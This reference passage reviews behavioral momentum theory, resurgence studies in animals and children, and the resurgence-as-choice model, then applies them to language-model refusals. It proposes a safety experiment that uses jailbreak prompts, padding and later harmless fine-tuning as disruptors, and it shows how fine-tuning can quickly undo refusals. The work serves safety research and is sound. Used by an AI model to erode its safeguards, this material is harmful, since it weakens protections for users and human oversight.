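An experiment by McComas and colleagues, which Costa and colleagues describe, avoids this problem because it used extinction as the disruptor. Students could click for one point in both contexts, and a second option was worth eight points in one context and two in the other. Of the three students who finished, two clicked the one-point option more persistently where the other option had been worth eight. This result fits the theory, and the contexts differed only in reward size. The two studies included only ten students, so the effect of reward size in people remains uncertain. The pigeon evidence also began with a small study, Nevin's 1974 experiment on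 reward size, in which only one of two birds showed a clear difference.

### An equation for resurgence

The theory's most important test came from resurgence, the return of an old behavior when the behavior that replaced it stops being rewarded. Clinicians care about resurgence because it can occur after functional communication training, a common treatment for aggression or self-injury. For example, a child who has learned to hit to get a toy back is taught to hand over a picture card instead, and hitting no longer brings the toy. If an adult is then too busy to respond to the card, the hitting may return.

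Shahan and Sweeney (2011), in *A model of resurgence based on behavioral momentum theory*, extended the theory to this case by giving alternative reinforcement two opposite roles. It disrupts the old behavior while it lasts, and it also adds to the reinforcement in the context, which strengthens the old behavior for later. A version for clinicians appears in Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*. In logarithmic form it is:

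log(Bt/Bo) = −t(c + dr + pRa) / (r + Ra)^0.5

The left side is again the logarithm of the proportion of baseline, this time after t sessions of extinction. The top of the fraction is the disruption and the bottom is the mass.

The disruption is the sum of three terms, all of which grow with t. The constant c is the effect of breaking the link between the old behavior and its reward. The term dr represents how noticeable the change is. It increases with r, the rate of reinforcement the old behavior used to earn, because losing frequent rewards is easier to notice than losing rare ones. The term pRa is the suppression caused by alternative reinforcement at rate Ra. The mass depends on both r and Ra because, in the theory, every reward in the context adds to mass.

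When the alternative reward stops, the suppression it caused (pRa) falls to zero at once. The strength it added remains, because Ra is part of the context's reinforcement history and so stays in the mass. The table shows the effect with illustrative values (c = 1, d = 0.001, p = 0.05).

| Earlier reward for old behavior, per hour | Alternative reward, per hour | Sessions of treatment | Old behavior in last treatment session | Old behavior one session after alternative reward stops |
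|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 5 | 1% of baseline | 26% |
| 60 | none | 5 | 21% | 15% |
| 15 | 60 | 5 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 60 | 15 | 5 | 9% | 18% |
| 60 | 60 | 15 | almost 0% | 3% |

In the second row, the old behavior undergoes extinction alone, with no alternative reward to end after session five, so it keeps declining. Alternative reward reduces the old behavior much more than extinction alone during treatment, but leaves more of it afterward. The last three rows suggest that resurgence can be reduced by rewarding the old behavior less often before treatment, rewarding the replacement less often, or treating for longer.

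Mace suggested another way to avoid the problem. A therapist could first establish the new behavior in a clearly different setting and then bring it into the original one, so that the rewards that built the new behavior would add no mass to the old one. Nevin and Grace thought this idea was sensible but untested.

### Rats that did not fit the model

Shahan later tested the model with Andrew Craig in a 2016 paper, *Behavioral momentum theory fails to account for the effects of reinforcement rate on resurgence*. Their rats first pressed a lever for frequent or infrequent food. The lever then stopped producing food, and poking a nose into a hole produced it often for some rats, seldom for others and never for a control group. Finally, the nose-pokes stopped producing food too.

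The results contradicted the model at each stage. Among rats that got no alternative food, those trained with frequent food stopped pressing the lever sooner than those trained with infrequent food. Infrequent alternative food made lever pressing last longer than no alternative food did, although alternative food suppresses pressing in the model. In the final stage, the rats that had earned frequent alternative food pressed the lever about as much as those that had earned it infrequently, but pressing rose again only in the frequent group.

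Parts of the model can fit the evidence with other parameter values. For instance, the term dr allows rich training to speed up extinction, but with no alternative food this happens only when r is greater than c/d. With the values in the table, that threshold is 1,000 rewards an hour, far more than rats earn in such experiments. A larger d would lower the threshold but would also weaken the prediction that rich contexts protect behavior. Craig and Shahan concluded that the model misdescribes how reinforcer rates affect persistence and resurgence.

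Each rat had only one schedule for the lever, and the theory has always worked best when rich and lean contexts alternate for the same learner, so the experiment is limited evidence about multiple schedules. It still counts against the resurgence model, which was meant to cover ordinary treatments in which nothing alternates. In a 2017 review, Nevin, Craig, Shahan and three others accepted that the theory's extension to resurgence was flawed, but defended its account of some other kinds of relapse.

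### Resurgence as a choice

Shahan and Craig's replacement, *Resurgence as Choice* (2017), drops the concept of mass. In this account, a learner divides its behavior between options according to their relative value, as in Herrnstein's work on choice. An option's value is an average of the reinforcement it has produced, with recent sessions counting more than old ones. Researchers now call the account the temporally weighted matching law.

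Take a pigeon that earned 60 rewards an hour by pecking a red key for ten sessions, then 60 an hour by pecking a blue key for five sessions while red paid nothing. After that neither key pays. In a simplified version of the account, each session's weight is one divided by the square of how many sessions ago it was:

| Unrewarded sessions since blue stopped paying | Value of red | Value of blue | Red's share of total value |
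|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 55.6 | 7% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 18.6 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 35% |

Red never gains value, but its share rises because blue was rewarded more recently and so loses more value as unrewarded sessions accumulate. On this account, the old behavior returns because the alternative has become worse, and the alternative reward never strengthened the old behavior.

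In the full model, the learner's overall activity also depends on total value, so resurgence fades as both options lose value. Weights fall off more steeply after rich training than after lean training, which lets the model reproduce the finding that rats trained with frequent food stopped responding sooner.

This account makes a less clear-cut prediction about leaner alternative reward than the momentum model does. Leaner reward gives the old behavior less competition, but it also leaves less total value to keep the learner active. The net result depends on the relative size of these two effects, which fits the mixed findings but makes this part of the account difficult to refute.

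Some clinical evidence supports the choice account. In *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten years of ten journals and found only seven studies that had used either model in advance to plan treatment for problem behavior or predict its outcome. One of the seven varied how quickly reward for the replacement behavior declined. Problem behavior stayed low when the reward fell in fixed steps, and returned more strongly in children who experienced larger drops early on. The choice account predicts this, because a large drop sharply raises the relative value of the problem behavior.

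An account that simply averages past rewards may still be incomplete. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research in which animals showed less resurgence later if they had alternated during treatment between sessions with and without alternative reward. The animals probably learn that when the alternative reward is absent, the old behavior won't be rewarded either.

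Mark Bouton's laboratory has long argued for a related explanation, in which the alternative rewards are part of the setting where the learner found out that the old behavior no longer works. When those rewards stop, the setting changes and the learner falls back on what it learned before. Context is central to both theories, but in Bouton's the learner uses it as a cue to which lesson applies, while in momentum theory it matters because of the rewards accumulated in it.

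### Twenty-four children in colored rooms

*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct clinical test of the resurgence equation. It pooled four studies by the same group, with 24 children treated for severe destructive behavior such as aggression and self-injury. Most of the children were diagnosed with autism.

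Each child experienced two conditions in distinct settings, such as a room with yellow lights and posters and a room with blue ones. Destructive behavior first earned something the child wanted, usually about 20 seconds with a toy. A communication response then earned it instead. In the last phase, neither behavior earned it. Only one setting included a change that the equation predicts will reduce resurgence. Each child therefore alternated between signaled contexts, the arrangement in which the theory's predictions have held up best.

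The researchers left out three children whose destructive behavior barely returned in either setting, since there was almost no resurgence to reduce. The table covers the other 21. A negative number means the change made resurgence worse.

| Change | Children with less resurgence, by proportion of baseline | Median reduction | Children with less resurgence, by raw rate | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
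| Less frequent reward for destructive behavior before treatment | 6 of 6 | 67% | 3 of 6 | 10% |
| Less frequent reward for communication | 1 of 3 | −97% | 1 of 3 | −48% |
| Three times as many treatment sessions | 4 of 6 | 47% | 4 of 6 | 37% |
| All three together | 6 of 6 | 64% | 4 of 6 | 32% |

The top row clearly supports the theory only when destructive behavior is measured as a proportion of its baseline rate. Some children had behaved destructively more often under the leaner schedule before treatment, so the same amount of later behavior was a smaller proportion of their baseline. One boy, Owen, counted as a success by that measure, even though he averaged 11 destructive acts a minute under the leaner schedule, where the theory predicted fewer, and 9.8 under the other.

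Both measures are valid. Momentum theory makes predictions about proportions, and by that measure all six children moved in the predicted direction. But half of them did worse in how often they hit, which is what a parent cares about. The median reduction was only 10 percent, so earlier reward may have had little effect on how much destructive behavior returned, and much of the apparent benefit may have come from dividing by different baselines.

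Rewarding communication less often is the harder test of the theory, because here the theory departs most from common sense. It predicts that generously rewarding a good alternative strengthens the bad behavior it replaces. The result comes from three children, so it can't settle much, but Mitteer and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt that persistence depends on how often reward and context occur together. They describe the wider literature on this point as increasingly mixed.

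The evidence that longer treatment helps is weak, even though four of six children improved. A follow-up that compared a much wider range of durations found no consistent effect, and another laboratory's analysis of 40 cases found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant. These results are also hard to explain under the choice account, which implies that longer treatment should help because it pushes the old rewards further into the past.

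Measured as a proportion of baseline, the combined treatment did no better than leaner early reward alone, so the leaner early reward may have produced most of the combined treatment's effect. The groups were too small for the researchers to run statistical tests. They called momentum theory an imperfect framework for resurgence and recommended considering alternatives such as the temporally weighted matching law. Their data are better evidence against parts of momentum theory than for the temporally weighted matching law, which the four studies were not designed to test.

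### Reward for another behavior where refusal is trained

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests under a particular system prompt, then rewards some other behavior under the same prompt. Momentum theory predicts that refusals will become less frequent but harder to disrupt. The choice account also predicts fewer refusals, because refusing now has a smaller share of the total value. But it has no equivalent of behavioral mass, which the extra reward increases in momentum theory, so it gives no reason to expect refusals to hold up better in absolute terms.

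This assumes that the two behaviors compete. If the added reward is for helping with harmless requests and the model reliably distinguishes those from harmful ones, it should have little effect on refusals. The reward matters when the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, or when the rewarded behavior is a different way of answering the same request, such as a partial answer.

Herrnstein's equation can be used to estimate roughly how large these effects are. If refusing has a value of 60 and everything else has a value of 5, the model refuses 92 percent of the time. Adding a competing behavior with a value of 55 lowers that to 50 percent. If later training stops rewarding refusal until its value drops to 15, while the competing behavior keeps its reward, the refusal rate falls to 20 percent, compared with 75 percent without the competing reward. In this example, the added reward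 makes refusals less persistent by either measure.

The comparison is closer if both rewards stop. When both values fall to a quarter of their former level, the model that had the added reward refuses 44 percent of the time, and the model without it refuses 75 percent. These rates are 0.89 and 0.81 of the models' respective baselines, so the added reward seems to have made refusal more resistant to change, much as momentum theory predicts, even though it also made refusal far less frequent. Comparing only proportions of baseline could therefore make the two theories look alike.

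Raw refusal rates distinguish the two accounts better. In this simple version of the choice account, a competing reward always reduces refusal's share of the value, so the model with the added reward can never refuse more often than the other. In Nevin's pigeons, the rates did cross over, and pecking ended up faster in the context with extra food. The full choice model can sometimes produce a crossover too, because extra reward raises a learner's overall activity. That explanation is hard to apply to a language model, which produces some response to every request and has no obvious equivalent of a pigeon that stops working.

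The timing of the added reward could also matter. Nevin and Grace discuss an experiment in which free rewards, given before animals had learned to respond for cocaine, interfered with that learning. They reply that extra reward cannot strengthen a response that does not yet exist. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) gives a reason for the interference, based on the idea that learning depends on the difference between expected and actual reward. Extra rewards raise what the learner expects in a context, so each reward for the target behavior teaches it less. By that reasoning, adding reward before a model refuses reliably could slow the learning of refusal, whichever account of persistence is right.

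## What the theory would predict for refusals, and how to test it

Behavioral momentum theory relates a signal, a response and a consequence, and reinforcement learning gives a language model all three. The theory's equations have no term for hunger or nerve cells, so researchers could extend them unchanged from pigeons to goldfish and college students. Only an experiment can show whether they also describe refusals. To design one, researchers must decide what counts as a context, a reinforcer and a unit of time for a model.

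### The best case for applying the theory

A refusal is one side of a discrimination, since a well-trained model declines harmful requests and helps with similar harmless ones. Nevin, Milo and colleagues (2003), in *Accuracy of Discrimination, Rate of Responding, and Resistance to Change*, tested whether accuracy at a discrimination follows the theory. Their pigeons pecked a center key to start short trials, which became available every 30 seconds on average. The key showed a vertical or a tilted line, and the bird then chose the matching line from two side keys. A correct choice produced food with a probability of 0.80 in the rich context and 0.20 in the lean one. Accuracy kept a larger proportion of its baseline in the rich context under all four disruptors, which were extra feeding, free food between contexts, extinction, and a delay between the sample and the choice.

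Of the animal experiments, the one that measured birds' accuracy is the closest parallel to a model refusing or complying. Accuracy, like a refusal rate, cannot exceed 100 percent, and a bird could be right or wrong only when a trial began, just as a model can refuse or comply only when it receives a request. But accuracy was generally higher in the rich context before disruption as well as during it, so the baselines were unequal.

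Developers often score refusals and helpful answers with different graders, so applying momentum theory requires assuming that both kinds of reward add to the same mass. Animal evidence for this assumption is encouraging. *Extension of Behavioral Momentum Theory to Conditions with Changing Reinforcer Rates* (Craig, 2017) describes two experiments, one in which free sweetened milk made rats' lever pressing for food more persistent, and another in which free food did the same for lever pressing for alcohol.

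Language models also show hints of this, though not in refusals. *No Reset* (2026) compared coding agents that worked on each task in a fresh session with the same agents working through a sequence of tasks without a reset. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored between 50.4 and 53.8 percent in fresh sessions. Without resets, DeepSeek lost about six percentage points on average across three settings, while the other two stayed within two points of their fresh-session scores. Models that perform similarly under calm conditions can therefore differ in persistence, as pigeons do.

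*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task partway through and measured how far the agent kept taking actions that suited the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased this persistence in all three simulated environments. It also reduced the model's attention to the text of its task, so the agents may have persisted because they missed the change. Neither study varied how much reward the models had received in a context, which is the variable the theory uses to predict persistence.

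Model training also suits the theory, which works best when rich and lean contexts alternate for the same learner, because a training batch usually mixes many kinds of request. In a 1998 rat experiment, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, lever pressing was more resistant to extinction under the richer of two schedules when they alternated within a session, as the theory predicts, but under the leaner one when they alternated from day to day.

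### What counts as a context for a model

A context needs a signal that the model can detect and that is present when the model is rewarded. The system prompt is the best candidate because a researcher can change it without changing the request. Topic is less convenient because switching from fraud to weapons also changes what the model has to refuse and how often it refuses.

Small details of format or wording can act as signals too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests and added a standard refusal statement to only about 51 of the answers, those containing a chosen keyword. Tying the statement to a keyword affected how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests. An experimenter who treats the system prompt as the only context may therefore have introduced another by accident through format or wording.

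A more serious problem is that the harmful request is also a signal. Suppose training rewards a model for refusing fraud requests and for answering cooking questions, both under the same system prompt. If the system prompt defines the context, the cooking rewards add mass to the refusals. If the topic defines it, the cooking rewards belong to a different context, and the theory predicts that they make the refusals less persistent, because behavior in one context persists less when alternating contexts are richer in reward. The theory does not specify which signal a model will treat as the context. Nevin's 1990 pigeon experiment avoided this ambiguity by lighting both keys at once in the same color. The equivalent for a model is a single message that contains both a harmful request and another way to earn reward.

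### Rewards per hour without hours

The clearest reinforcer for a model is the reward score in reinforcement learning. A fair test should therefore give every context the same supervised fine-tuning and vary only the later rewards.

The rewards should be either one or zero, with no penalties, because if training punishes compliance, a refusal is partly a way of avoiding punishment. In 1996, Nevin knew of no research on whether ordinary rewards add mass to behavior maintained by escape, such as ignoring requests in order to escape a chore. It is also safer to vary how often rewards come than how large they are, since reward size made no consistent difference for the students Costa and colleagues tested.

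Finding an equivalent for the hour is harder. For a pigeon, an hour in a context is an hour with that context's light on. The nearest equivalent for a model is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it processes while the signal is present. The reinforcer rate is then the number of rewards per million tokens in that context.

Engineers are more likely to track the share of episodes that earn a reward, where an episode is one prompt and the answer to it, or the total number of rewards. These quantities can differ widely, as in this invented example:

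| Context | Episodes | Tokens per episode | Share of episodes rewarded | Total rewards | Rewards per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long training | 10,000 | 500 | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Short answers | 2,000 | 500 | 80% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Long answers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 400 |

Momentum theory predicts the firmest refusals in the short-answer context and a tie between the other two, because it holds that persistence depends only on the rate. With the exponents of 0.35 and 0.5 from the animal research, the short-answer context should have 1.6 to 2 times the mass of either of the others. If persistence depended on the total instead, refusals would be firmest in the long-training context. If it depended on the share, they would be equally firm in the short-answer and long-answer contexts and weaker in the long-training context.

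Counting tokens is a judgment call, since one could also argue for counting training updates or episodes. If episodes are the right unit, rate and share are the same. A first experiment can avoid the issue by keeping episodes equal in length and number, and later ones can separate the quantities.

The total number of rewards must matter at some point, because a single reward cannot build as much persistence as a thousand. Nevin cites a 1971 experiment in which pigeons given three reinforcers made about seven times as many responses in extinction as pigeons given none. But the theory has no term for how mass builds up. According to Craig, the experiments behind it held reinforcer rates constant for a long time before testing, so nobody knew how quickly mass accumulates. When he changed the rates during training, his pigeons' persistence depended mostly on recent rates. In a model's training,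 the share of rewarded answers usually rises as the model improves, so a test should hold reward rates steady for a long time before any disruption.

### Three predictions about refusals

The theory's simplest prediction is that refusals should resist disruption better in a context where reward is more frequent, even if the model initially refuses equally often in both contexts. Suppose refusals earn a reward in 15 of every 100 episodes in a lean context and 60 of every 100 in a rich one, and the model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests in both. If a disruptor lowers the refusal rate to 60 percent in the lean context, the theory's equations predict a rate of 70 to 73 percent in the rich one, depending on the exponent.

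Rewarding other good behavior should have the same effect. If 15 episodes in 100 earn a reward for refusing and another 45 earn one for correctly answering a harmless question, the total is again 60, and refusals should again fall only to 70–73 percent. This is the theory's most distinctive prediction for refusals, because the additional rewards are not for refusing.

The prediction depends on an assumption that Nevin examined in his work on compliance. He analyzed a therapy in which a person receives several easy requests, such as "give me five", before a difficult one. Rewards for complying with the easy requests should add mass to everything the person does in that setting, including ignoring difficult requests, but Nevin argued that a behavior that never occurs has no momentum, whatever its mass.

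For language models, the competing behavior is complying with a harmful request. Additional reward in a context might strengthen compliance as well as refusal, and a model that refuses 90 percent of the time still complies the other 10 percent. Momentum theory predicts firmer refusals only if the rewards strengthen refusal more than compliance.

The theory also implies that a near-perfect refusal rate is a poor guide to how firm the refusals are. Nevin and Grace compare reinforced behavior to reinforced concrete, where the number of steel rods in a wall is hidden but makes a difference under a heavy enough load. Similarly, a model could refuse 99 percent of harmful requests in each of two contexts, one with four times the reward rate of the other, and the difference in firmness would show only when something disrupted the refusals.

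### Choosing a measure near the ceiling

Refusal rates are often so close to 100 percent that the choice of measure can reverse a result. For example, a disruptor might lower a model's refusal rate from 99 to 90 percent under a system prompt for a banking assistant, and from 90 to 75 percent under one for a coding assistant.

| Measure | Banking assistant | Coding assistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
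| Percentage points lost | 9 | 15 | Banking |
| Proportion of baseline | 0.91 | 0.83 | Banking |
| Loss in logits | 2.4 | 1.1 | Coding |
| Growth in requests not refused | 10 times | 2.5 times | Coding |

The logits here use natural logarithms. Under the banking prompt, the disruptor cuts the odds of refusal from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11. Under the coding prompt, it cuts them from 9:1 to 3:1, a factor of 3. By the theory's original equation, refusals have about 1.9 times as much mass under the banking prompt as under the coding prompt, even though their logit falls more than twice as far with the banking prompt.

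Both calculations are correct. Proportion of baseline measures how much of the earlier behavior survives, which is the original theory's concern, but it suits pecking rates better than refusal rates near 100 percent. A change in logits measures how far the disruptor shifted the model's tendency to refuse, so it is more useful when the contexts start at different levels. It is also closer to Killeen and Nevin's revision of the theory. A developer deciding whether a product is safe mainly needs to know how many harmful requests the model fails to refuse under attack, here 10 in 100 compared with 25 in 100.

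Tonneau and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring resistance to change at the within-session level*, warn that dividing by the baseline can create a false difference if the disruptor doesn't reduce behavior multiplicatively. They instead fitted models of disruption to rats' raw response rates, and the theory's central prediction still held. Researchers could do the same for refusals by checking whether a disruptor multiplies the refusal rate by a constant or subtracts a constant from its logit.

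A better solution is to match the refusal rates before the disruption. If two contexts begin at the same rate, every measure in the table puts them in the same order. Matching would also remove the distortion from dividing by different baselines. In a hypothetical example from Mitteer and colleagues, a child performs 2 destructive acts a minute in one condition and 4 in the other, a twofold difference. Dividing by baselines of 8 and 4 gives 0.25 and 1.0, a fourfold difference.

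The best level for matching is about 90 percent. At 99 percent, failures are so rare that researchers need about nine times as many answers to estimate the logit with the same precision.

Even with matched rates, a count of refusals can miss differences in how strongly the model leans toward refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined 658 rewritten prompts that had drawn no detectable refusal from a model and calculated how likely the model was to produce a particular seven-token refusal. The average log-probability of that refusal was −8.4 on the rewritten prompts and −24.5 on the originals. By this average, the rewriting made the refusal about ten million times as likely.

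*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer to the same prompt. If these were the only two possible answers, the margin would equal the logit of the refusal rate. But a model can refuse or help in many ways, and longer answers have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens. Changes in the margin for a fixed pair of answers are therefore more informative than its absolute value.

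Margins also depend on the prompt's format. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing raw margins across models, attacks or formats. They recorded a margin at every step as models wrote their answers, then placed it on a scale between reference values for harmful and harmless requests in the same format. One type of jailbreak had similar success rates on two open models, Llama (55.0 percent) and Qwen (58.3 percent), but the models' margins differed by 0.57 units on the adjusted scale, where one unit is the gap between the harmful and harmless references. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.03) because each condition had only 60 harmful requests, but it suggests that similar failure rates can come from different internal patterns.

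### A proposed experiment with three contexts

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal, and no one is known to have run it. It copies the three contexts that Nevin, Tota and colleagues used with pigeons in 1990. The subject is a small open model, with perhaps a few billion weights, that already refuses most harmful requests. Researchers need the weights to train the model, copy it and read its log-probabilities.

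Each context has a short system prompt. The prompts differ only in an arbitrary word, such as a color name, and none mentions safety. Every message contains a harmful request and an easy arithmetic problem. The model should refuse the request and solve the problem, and it can earn a reward for either.

| Context | Rewards for refusing, per 100 episodes | Rewards for arithmetic, per 100 episodes | Total | Predicted resistance of refusals |
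|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 15 | 0 | 15 | Lowest |
| Lean plus alternative | 15 | 45 | 60 | High |
| Rich | 60 | 0 | 60 | High, about equal to lean plus alternative |

The rewards need to work like a variable-interval schedule, so that a small change in the refusal rate does not change the reward rate. In the lean context, for example, the training program picks 15 refusals at random from each set of 100 episodes and rewards only those. The model then receives 15 rewards whether it refuses 85 times or 95.

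Ordinary reinforcement learning often applies a reward to the whole answer. A reward for arithmetic would then also reinforce the refusal in the same answer, and the lean-plus-alternative context would become a second rich context. To prevent this, each reward should update the model only on the tokens it was given for.

All three contexts appear in every batch, with the same requests and equal numbers of episodes of equal length. The model should refuse reliably before the arithmetic rewards begin, since *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* suggests that extra reward can slow the learning of a new response. Training then continues until the refusal rates are stable. Costa and colleagues treated response rates as stable when they varied by no more than 15 percent, but this is too loose for a rate near 90 percent, where a limit of two percentage points would be more suitable.

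The rich context may produce more refusals than the others by the end of training, so the researchers match refusal rates across the three contexts before disruption. From a large set of requests not used in training, they keep those that the model refuses about equally often in all three contexts, at around 90 percent. They then discard the answers used for this selection and measure the baseline with new ones, because otherwise some requests would seem to match only by chance. If too few requests qualify, the contexts have not been matched, and dividing by the baseline will not solve the problem.

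The researchers should also record refusal margins and repeat the analysis on requests with similar margins. Momentum theory treats mass as separate from the current tendency to respond, so its prediction should still hold in this stricter comparison. They should also check whether the content of the refusals differs between contexts, for example by training a classifier to identify the context from the refusal alone. The classifier should be right only one time in three, the rate expected by chance. Refusal rates on harmless requests should also be about equal across contexts. Otherwise, a context where refusals seem firm may just be one where the model refuses everything.

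Nevin's birds had to return to their normal schedules between disruptors. A model is easier to test because researchers can copy it after training and apply each disruptor to a fresh copy.

One disruptor is a long stretch of harmless text before the request. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes four kinds of padding: random tokens, unrelated text, related text, and other tasks. Unrelated text is the best choice here. *When Refusals Fail* notes that related text about a subject such as fraud could itself raise the refusal rate, and its set of other tasks included harmful ones. The context's color word should appear again just before the request, so that refusals don't drop simply because the model lost track of the context. Testing several lengths of text gives several strengths of disruption.

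A standard robustness test can also serve as a disruptor, with the same published jailbreak prompts used in each context. An adaptive attacker would be a poor choice because it might apply more force in contexts where refusals are harder to break, and behavioral mass can be compared across contexts only when the force is equal.

The remaining disruptor is later training on harmless questions and answers, without any of the three signals. The researchers test refusals in all three contexts at regular intervals during this training. They should record the log-probabilities of refusing and of helping separately, as well as the margin, because in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the signal for refusal still grew through the model's layers after harmless fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger.

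Momentum theory predicts that, under every disruptor, refusals will fall least in the rich and lean-plus-alternative contexts and most in the lean one. The most important comparison is between lean and lean plus alternative, because refusing earns the same reward in both. If adding the arithmetic rewards does not make refusals more resistant to disruption, the theory's central claim has failed for this model, even if refusals fall less in the rich context than in the lean one.

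The disruption has to be fairly strong. If it lowers the refusal rate in the lean context from 90 to 60 percent, the smaller of the predicted effects is about 10 percentage points, and 350 independent answers per context would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. If the rate falls only to 85 percent, the predicted difference is about two points, and the experiment would need more than 5,000 answers per context.

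Repeated answers to one request are not independent, so the number of different requests matters more than the number of samples per request. Two graders should judge every answer, and the researchers should decide in advance how to count disagreements. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that disagreements were concentrated in borderline responses.

A single training run is not enough either, because chance differences between runs could look like an effect of reward. Three color words can be assigned to three reward schedules in six ways. Training one model for each assignment would ensure that no word is always paired with the rich schedule, and training two for each would give a better estimate of the variation between runs.

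**Separating rate from total and share.** In the main experiment, the rich context has a higher reward rate than the lean one, more rewards in total and a larger share of refusals that are rewarded. Giving the lean context four times as many episodes would equalize the totals but not the rates, and the theory predicts that refusals would still be firmer in the rich context. Making each episode in the rich context four times as long, by adding neutral text, would equalize the rates per token but not the shares. If tokens are the right replacement for hours, refusals should be no firmer in the rich context than in the lean one.

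Researchers could also train three separate models, each in only one context. The animal results are less consistent when contexts don't alternate, so a difference that appears when one model learns all three contexts may shrink or disappear when each model learns only one.

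## The objection that reward trains networks differently from animals

Behavioral momentum theory gives each learned behavior a rate and a separate mass. Language model training seems to have an equivalent only for the rate. Reward changes the probability of an answer, and the simplest update rule treats two models alike if they give an answer with the same probability, regardless of how much reward each received earlier. On this view, the three-context experiment should find no behavioral mass, because standard training has no way to store it.

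### A model with a single number

A toy model makes the argument easy to check. Suppose a model can answer one harmful request only by refusing or complying, and a single logit, t, sets the probability p that it refuses:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The model refuses 50 percent of the time at t = 0, 90 percent at t = 2.2 and 99 percent at t = 4.6. A real model has billions of weights and writes a refusal token by token, so the numbers that follow illustrate the logic and are not forecasts of any training run.

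A policy-gradient method samples an answer, scores it, and moves t so as to make rewarded answers more likely. A sampled refusal raises t by its reward times 1 − p, and a sampled compliance lowers t by its reward times p. The model refuses with probability p and complies with probability 1 − p, so the average works out as:

average change in t = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (reward for refusing − reward for complying)

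*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the general formula, in which the push on each answer is proportional to its probability times the gap between its value and the average value of the answers in that situation. With two answers, it reduces to the formula above.

Free reward doesn't affect the average update in this equation, because adding the same amount to the rewards for refusing and complying leaves the difference between them unchanged. Engineers rely on this when they subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, to make updates less noisy. This subtraction removes rewards like the extra grain that made Nevin's pigeons more persistent.

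Extinction has no effect either. If refusing and complying both earn nothing, the difference in reward is zero, and so is the expected change in the refusal rate. A pigeon whose pecks stop producing grain eventually stops pecking, but the toy model would go on refusing at the same average rate. Lowering that rate requires rewarding compliance more than refusal.

The last consequence contradicts momentum theory most directly. Suppose training rewards refusals four times as often under one system prompt as under another, and stops in each context when the refusal rate reaches 90 percent. Training then ends at t = 2.2 in both contexts. Any later training that gives the same rewards in both contexts changes t equally in both, as does any jailbreak that subtracts a fixed amount from t. The refusals are therefore equally persistent, whereas momentum theory predicts more persistent refusals in the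 context with more frequent rewards.

### How long a refusal takes to learn and to undo

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the model refuses half the time to 0.0099 when it refuses 99 percent of the time, so the average update shrinks about 25-fold. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, an example of refusal raises t by 1 − p and an example of compliance lowers it by p, regardless of how the model would have responded by itself.

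The table shows how long each method takes to raise the refusal rate from 50 percent to a given level, and then to bring it back to 50 percent. Time is in units of 1/learning rate. For the policy gradient, the favored answer receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0.

| Refusal rate reached | Policy gradient, to learn | Policy gradient, to undo | Fine-tuning, to learn | Fine-tuning, to undo |
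|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 13 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 108 | 108 | 103 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 | 1,013 | 1,005 | 7.9 |

A policy gradient is slow to undo a refusal because a model that refuses 99 percent of the time rarely produces a compliant answer for training to reward. Fine-tuning supplies the compliant answer directly, so its initial push toward compliance is 0.99, compared with 0.0099 for the policy gradient. The same 99 percent refusal rate is therefore very persistent under policy-gradient training but fragile under fine-tuning, and no single value of behavioral mass can describe both. Experiments on fine-tuned models are needed to test whether real models lose refusals this quickly.

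Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved a general version of this asymmetry for a choice between two actions. Undoing policy-gradient updates takes at least as many updates in the opposite direction. With the update used in fine-tuning, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number being undone. They saw slow unlearning as a defect because an agent often has to correct early mistakes, but it would make refusals harder to remove, though only by reinforcement learning.

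They also considered a learning rate that falls with the square root of the number of updates. Undoing 100 policy-gradient updates then takes at least 261 updates. Older learning looks more durable only because the steps have become smaller, and anyone who resumes training can make them larger again.

In the toy model, more frequent reward makes refusals harder to undo only if it also makes them more frequent. If training lasts just long enough for the refusal rate in a lean context to reach 99.0 percent, the rate in a context with four times the reward reaches 99.8 percent in the same number of updates. A test with a hundred requests could easily miss that difference, yet the refusals in the richer context would take four times as long to undo by policy gradient. When refusal rates are near 100 percent, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of a slightly higher rate for behavioral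 mass.

### Groups in which every answer is a refusal

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *ExTra* (2026) includes a proof that a group produces no reward-driven update if all its answers earn the same reward. This applies to a group of eight refusals whether all of them are rewarded or none are.

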